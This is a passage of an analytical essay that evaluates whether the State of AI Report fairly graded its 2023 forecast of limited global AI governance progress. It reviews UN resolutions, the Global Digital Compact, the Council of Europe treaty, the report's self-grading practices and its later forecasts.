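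The resolution's wording is cautious throughout. Of its fifteen operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants done, eleven begin with "encourages" or "calls upon". It asks governments to include AI in their development plans only "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. The only paragraph with a deadline asks the UN's own Secretary-General to report to the Assembly's eightieth session, which began in September 2025, on the difficulties developing countries face.

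Neither resolution is binding, despite near-universal support, because both are recommendations regardless of how many states vote for or co-sponsor them. Support was broad partly because the resolutions demanded little, which gave governments little reason to object. Still, they show that the United States and China could each accept a text led by the other.

### The Global Digital Compact and the bodies it created

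The Global Digital Compact went further than the two earlier resolutions by creating institutions, but it has the same legal status. The General Assembly adopted it at the Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024, eighteen days before the forecast window closed. The Compact is an annex to a broader resolution, the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted without a vote.

The UN's telecommunications agency reproduces the relevant part in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. Governments undertook to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI in line with international law, and to help developing countries build and govern AI systems. They also decided to establish two things within the UN:

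- an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from all regions, to assess the evidence on AI's effects, risks and opportunities;
- a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments and other interested groups would take part.

The panel resembles the 2023 proposals for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Benaich had described those proposals as confined to academic papers. Within a year governments had agreed in principle to create such a body, but on 10 October 2024 the panel had no members or rules of procedure, and the Dialogue had not begun.

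Agreeing on the details took another eleven months. On 26 August 2025, after several months of negotiations in New York, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which sets the terms for both bodies and gives the panel 40 members, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. A draft from that July, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), had limited both bodies to non-military AI. The UN formally launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, and the Secretary-General issued an open call for panel candidates, as IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* reported.

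Neither body can make rules, so nothing they produced in 2026 could oblige a government or a company to act. The panel assesses evidence. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a platform where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss cooperation and share good practice. The two bodies' influence depends on whether governments use the panel's assessments in national laws or in a later treaty, much as the climate panel's reports have informed climate negotiations.

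The Security Council is the UN body that can impose duties on states, because all member states have agreed under the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. The Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, but it would have to adopt a binding decision to create obligations.

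## The YES grade of October 2024, and whether it holds

Benaich and his co-author Alex Chalmers graded the forecast YES on slide 10 of the 2024 report, published on 10 October 2024. They gave one line of evidence: "The commitments from Bletchley and Seoul summits remain voluntary and high-level."

Slide 177 gives a fuller case. It counts the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Seoul Declaration as steps towards cooperation, but notes that some governments were less engaged than others. France wanted to move the discussion away from safety and was planning an "AI Action Summit" about the technology's benefits. The slide concludes that the work "remains high-level and non-binding" and expresses doubt that the keener governments could keep up the momentum.

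This evidence bears on only half of the forecast, because it describes voluntary commitments but doesn't show whether governments went beyond them. Two summits can produce voluntary texts while governments agree on something stronger elsewhere. Neither slide mentions the Council of Europe's treaty, the UN resolutions or the safety commitments that companies made at Seoul, nor does the text of any other slide. The treaty is the most serious omission, because the United States, Britain and the EU had signed it only five weeks earlier.

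The State of AI Report 2024 does cover binding rules. Slide 154 says the White House had decided to make the companies' pledges of July 2023 "binding" through an executive order, which a later president could revoke. Other slides cover the EU's AI Act and China's rules, which require developers to test a model on tens of thousands of questions before release. The report also says that Britain's new government planned to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law, though its timetable had slipped after industry objected. In California, the governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of foundation models subject to safety and liability rules. All of these are national or regional measures, so it was reasonable to leave them out of a grade on global governance.

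### What existed on 10 October 2024

| Instrument | Global reach | Binding | In force | Covers frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | Seven countries and the EU | No | Not applicable | Yes, as guidance |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China | No | Not applicable | Discusses their models, sets no duties |
| Seoul government texts | Up to 27 countries and the EU, without China | No | Not applicable | Discuss their models, set no duties |
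| Companies' Seoul commitments | 16 companies on three continents | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Council of Europe treaty | Ten signatories, without China | Yes, for states that ratify | No | Partly, as each state chooses |
| UN resolutions and Global Digital Compact | All UN member states | No | Not applicable | Not specifically |
| EU AI Act | One region | Yes | Yes, but main duties not yet due | Yes, from August 2025 |
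| US executive order | One country | Yes | Yes | Yes, above a computing threshold |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | One country | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No instrument was global, binding and in force at once. The most widely supported texts created no legal duties, and the rules that companies had to obey came from single jurisdictions. The treaty was the only international text that could create legal duties, but no state had yet ratified it.

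### Three ways to read the forecast

If the forecast meant that governments would agree on no binding text, YES is too generous, and the forecast earns a partial under the State of AI Report's own rules. The wording supports this reading, because "beyond high-level voluntary commitments" distinguishes agreements by legal form, and a treaty is binding. The best defence of YES rests on the word "global", since China took no part in the negotiations and most countries could not yet join the treaty. States may also meet some of the treaty's duties through voluntary measures. But the negotiators included Japan, Australia, Canada and Peru, so the treaty was not purely European. The objections are good reasons to call the progress limited, but limited progress still counts towards a partial grade.

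The forecast could also have meant that no binding global duty would be in force. *The Calls We Got Right*, the State of AI Report's page about its successful forecasts, later adopted this reading, summing up the outcome as declarations and voluntary safety commitments "but no binding global enforcement regime". On this reading, YES is clearly right. It also fits the reasons for the forecast in 2023, above all the rivalry between the United States and China, which was mainly a reason to doubt that a world agency would be created.

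A forecast with this meaning could hardly have failed. For it to fail, governments would have had to negotiate, sign and ratify a worldwide treaty within twelve months. Even the Council of Europe's treaty, after years of preparation, could not have entered into force before January 2025. The words "enforcement regime" made failure even less likely. The Council of Europe's treaty provides for no court or fines, so the forecast would have counted as correct even if every eligible state had ratified it. On a web page about the 2024 report, Benaich warns against replacing a precise forecast with "a broader claim that is easier to satisfy after the fact".

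Taken literally, the forecast was only that progress would be "limited", and that was true: no international text agreed in those twelve months had placed a legal duty on a frontier developer by the time of the grade. But it is hard to name an outcome, short of a working world regulator, that would clearly have proved the forecast wrong. The word "limited" is loose enough to fit the British government's description of the companies' Seoul commitments as a "historic first", the Council of Europe's description of its treaty as the first of its kind, and Benaich and Chalmers's view that global efforts had stalled that same year.

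The State of AI Report had run into this problem before, with a 2018 forecast that deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems, would continue to dominate discussion without major alternatives appearing. According to its scorecard, the report graded that forecast a partial a year later, with the reason "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this." It is also unclear how to evaluate the governance forecast, so by that precedent it would have earned a partial even if there had been no treaty.

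"Limited progress beyond voluntary commitments" allows for some progress, such as a treaty with ten signatories and no ratifications. YES is therefore defensible, though a partial grade would have been at least as easy to defend. The reason given for YES should have mentioned the treaty and explained why it was not enough to change the grade.

### What the hit is worth

On its accuracy page, the State of AI Report says a checkable forecast has "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The governance forecast had only a deadline. The report prefers to forecast unusual events because, according to the same page, "predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing."

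Their own record bears this out. Five of the 69 graded forecasts predicted that things would broadly stay as they were:

- deep learning would go on dominating the discussion (2018);
- self-driving cars would remain largely in research and development (2019);
- the chipmaker NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm (2020);
- progress on global AI governance would be limited (2023);
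- NVIDIA's challengers would make no meaningful dent in its position (2024).

Of the five forecasts, four were hits and one was a partial, which gives 90% with half credit for partials. The other 64 had 29 hits, 12 partials and 23 misses, or about 55%. Five forecasts are a small sample, and another reader might sort them differently, but the gap is in the direction the authors' own warning would suggest.

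Some forecasts of no change are harder to get right than others. The State of AI Report's forecast that NVIDIA would not end up buying Arm went against the declared plan of two large companies, so it was informative when it proved right. The forecast that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019 was safe, since the leader, Waymo, managed 1.45 million, but it included a number that anyone could check. The governance forecast went against few declared plans, because in October 2023 hardly any government was planning binding international rules for AI. The main exception was the Council of Europe's treaty, whose negotiators did what they had set out to do.

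One way to value a correct forecast is by how surprising it was, measured in bits as the base-2 logarithm of one divided by its probability beforehand. If an informed observer in October 2023 had put the chance of "limited progress" at 95%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the correct forecast would carry about 0.07 bits of information. A correct forecast of something with a 20% chance would carry about 2.3 bits, more than thirty times as much. The State of AI Report counts each as one hit and publishes no probabilities with its forecasts that would allow a better comparison.

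Outsiders can also be too quick to call a forecast obvious. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reviewed the 2025 edition in *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025) and wrote that its new forecasts "mostly seem like matters of course". A year later, only two of the ten were hits. One failed forecast was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents. It sounded plausible and failed partly because it set a threshold, which the governance forecast did not.

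Regrading the forecast would make little difference to the overall record. The 2023 list had 5 hits, 2 partials and 3 misses. Counting each partial as half a hit gives an accuracy of (5 + 1) / 10, or 60%.

| Accuracy with half credit | Graded a hit | Graded a partial | Graded a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten forecasts of 2023 | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| The six policy forecasts of 2018–2024 | 67% | 58% | 50% |
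| All 69 forecasts | 57.2% | 56.5% | 55.8% |

The strict rate for all 69 forecasts, which gives no credit for partials, would fall from 47.8% to 46.4% with either change. The grade matters more for the policy category, where this forecast is one of three hits. Policy is tied for second among the State of AI Report's nine topics, at 67%. If this forecast were graded a partial, policy would fall to sixth, behind research at 63%.

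### How reliable the self-grading is

The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts, and no outsider has to approve the grades. Its accuracy page advises readers to treat partial grades "with appropriate suspicion" and invites anyone who finds a grade too generous to dispute it using the published reason. Readers can also download the full data and read post-mortems on two missed forecasts, about humanoid robots and Apple.

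The State of AI Report has graded some of its predictions strictly. In 2019 it predicted that a quantum computing breakthrough at Google would lead to at least five new companies in quantum machine learning. The breakthrough came, but the report found only about four such companies and graded the prediction a partial. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), the launch essay for the 2025 edition, scored the 2024 forecasts 5 out of 10, although half credit for partials would have made it 6.

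The grades for the 2023 list are more generous. One forecast was originally that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for inference (running trained models). On the 2024 grading slide the forecast reads "acquires or builds", and the State of AI Report graded it YES. It cited no acquisition, only that Sam Altman was reportedly raising money for chips and that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft "continue to build" their own. This rewording is hard to reconcile with the accuracy page's promise that the original wording "is never edited after publication", although the online scorecard discloses the change.

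Two other grades also look lenient. The State of AI Report predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. It graded this YES, with the explanation that this had already happened the year before and that another song had reached number 27 in Germany. An event from before the forecast cannot fulfil it, and the German chart was not one of the two named. The report also gave a partial to its forecast that a generative AI company would be investigated over misuse in the 2024 US election, with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time."

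A strict grader would count all three as misses. The 2023 list would then have 3 hits, 1 partial and 6 misses, for a score of 35%, and grading governance as a partial would lower that to 30%. Other grades on the list are therefore more generous than the governance grade, which accounts for little of the difference between a lenient and a strict score.

The State of AI Report graded its governance forecast as originally worded and has counted it as a hit ever since, but its explanation has changed. In 2024, the reason given was that the summit commitments were still voluntary and high-level. Later, it was that no binding global enforcement regime existed. The later explanation comes closer to testing the forecast, but the report adopted it when the outcome was already known, and still does not mention the treaty.

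It is also unclear why this forecast is listed among the successes. The State of AI Report says the calls on that page mattered because they "anticipated a change" in how people build, fund, regulate or understand AI, but a forecast of limited progress anticipated very little change.

### The later governance forecasts

The 2024 report had no direct successor to this forecast. The closest prediction was that early implementation of the EU's AI Act would end up "softer than anticipated" because lawmakers worried that they had overreached. The 2025 report graded it a partial because the European Commission was phasing in obligations and relying first on a voluntary code for general-purpose models. The phasing is weak evidence because it was already part of the law, and Benaich and Chalmers had written on slide 156 of the 2024 report that enforcement would come in stages. In July 2026 the EU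 postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses, which is better evidence, but the forecast's deadline had already passed. The State of AI Report describes this as its most common kind of error, being right about the direction and wrong about the timing.

In October 2025 the State of AI Report made another forecast about international institutions, predicting that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. This forecast is much better than the 2023 one because it specifies a cause, a type of event and two organisations, and could easily turn out to be wrong.

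The State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* set out the criteria for grading a later forecast, that an AI attack would prompt an emergency international debate. A specific attack had to lead to an urgent session of the UN Security Council, or to NATO consultations of the kind that members can request when they feel threatened. Under these criteria a scheduled debate would not be enough, since the Council had already held one in September 2025, before the forecast was made. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a suitable attack, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets, with the model carrying out 80 to 90% of the operation. Members of the US Congress wrote letters and government agencies held briefings, but no emergency international debate followed.

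The *State of AI Report* nevertheless graded the forecast a partial in October 2026, because the Security Council had discussed AI risks that September. It had not established that an attack prompted the discussion or that the session was an emergency one, so it gave half credit for something much like what the Council had done a year earlier. The forecast was a miss by the standard in *State of AI Report 2025*, which introduced these forecasts and said that keeping every part of a forecast makes the scorecard "a test of the actual claim rather than a looser thematic match" (Benaich, 2025).

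None of the nine forecasts for 2027, published on 8 October 2026, concerns global governance. The State of AI Report classes two of them as policy, and both are about rules for consumers' AI agents. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for agents' purchases, and the other is that a US state will require businesses to accept cancellations and claims from agents. Both name an actor and an event that anyone could check, while another forecast on the list reads, in full, "AGI 2027."
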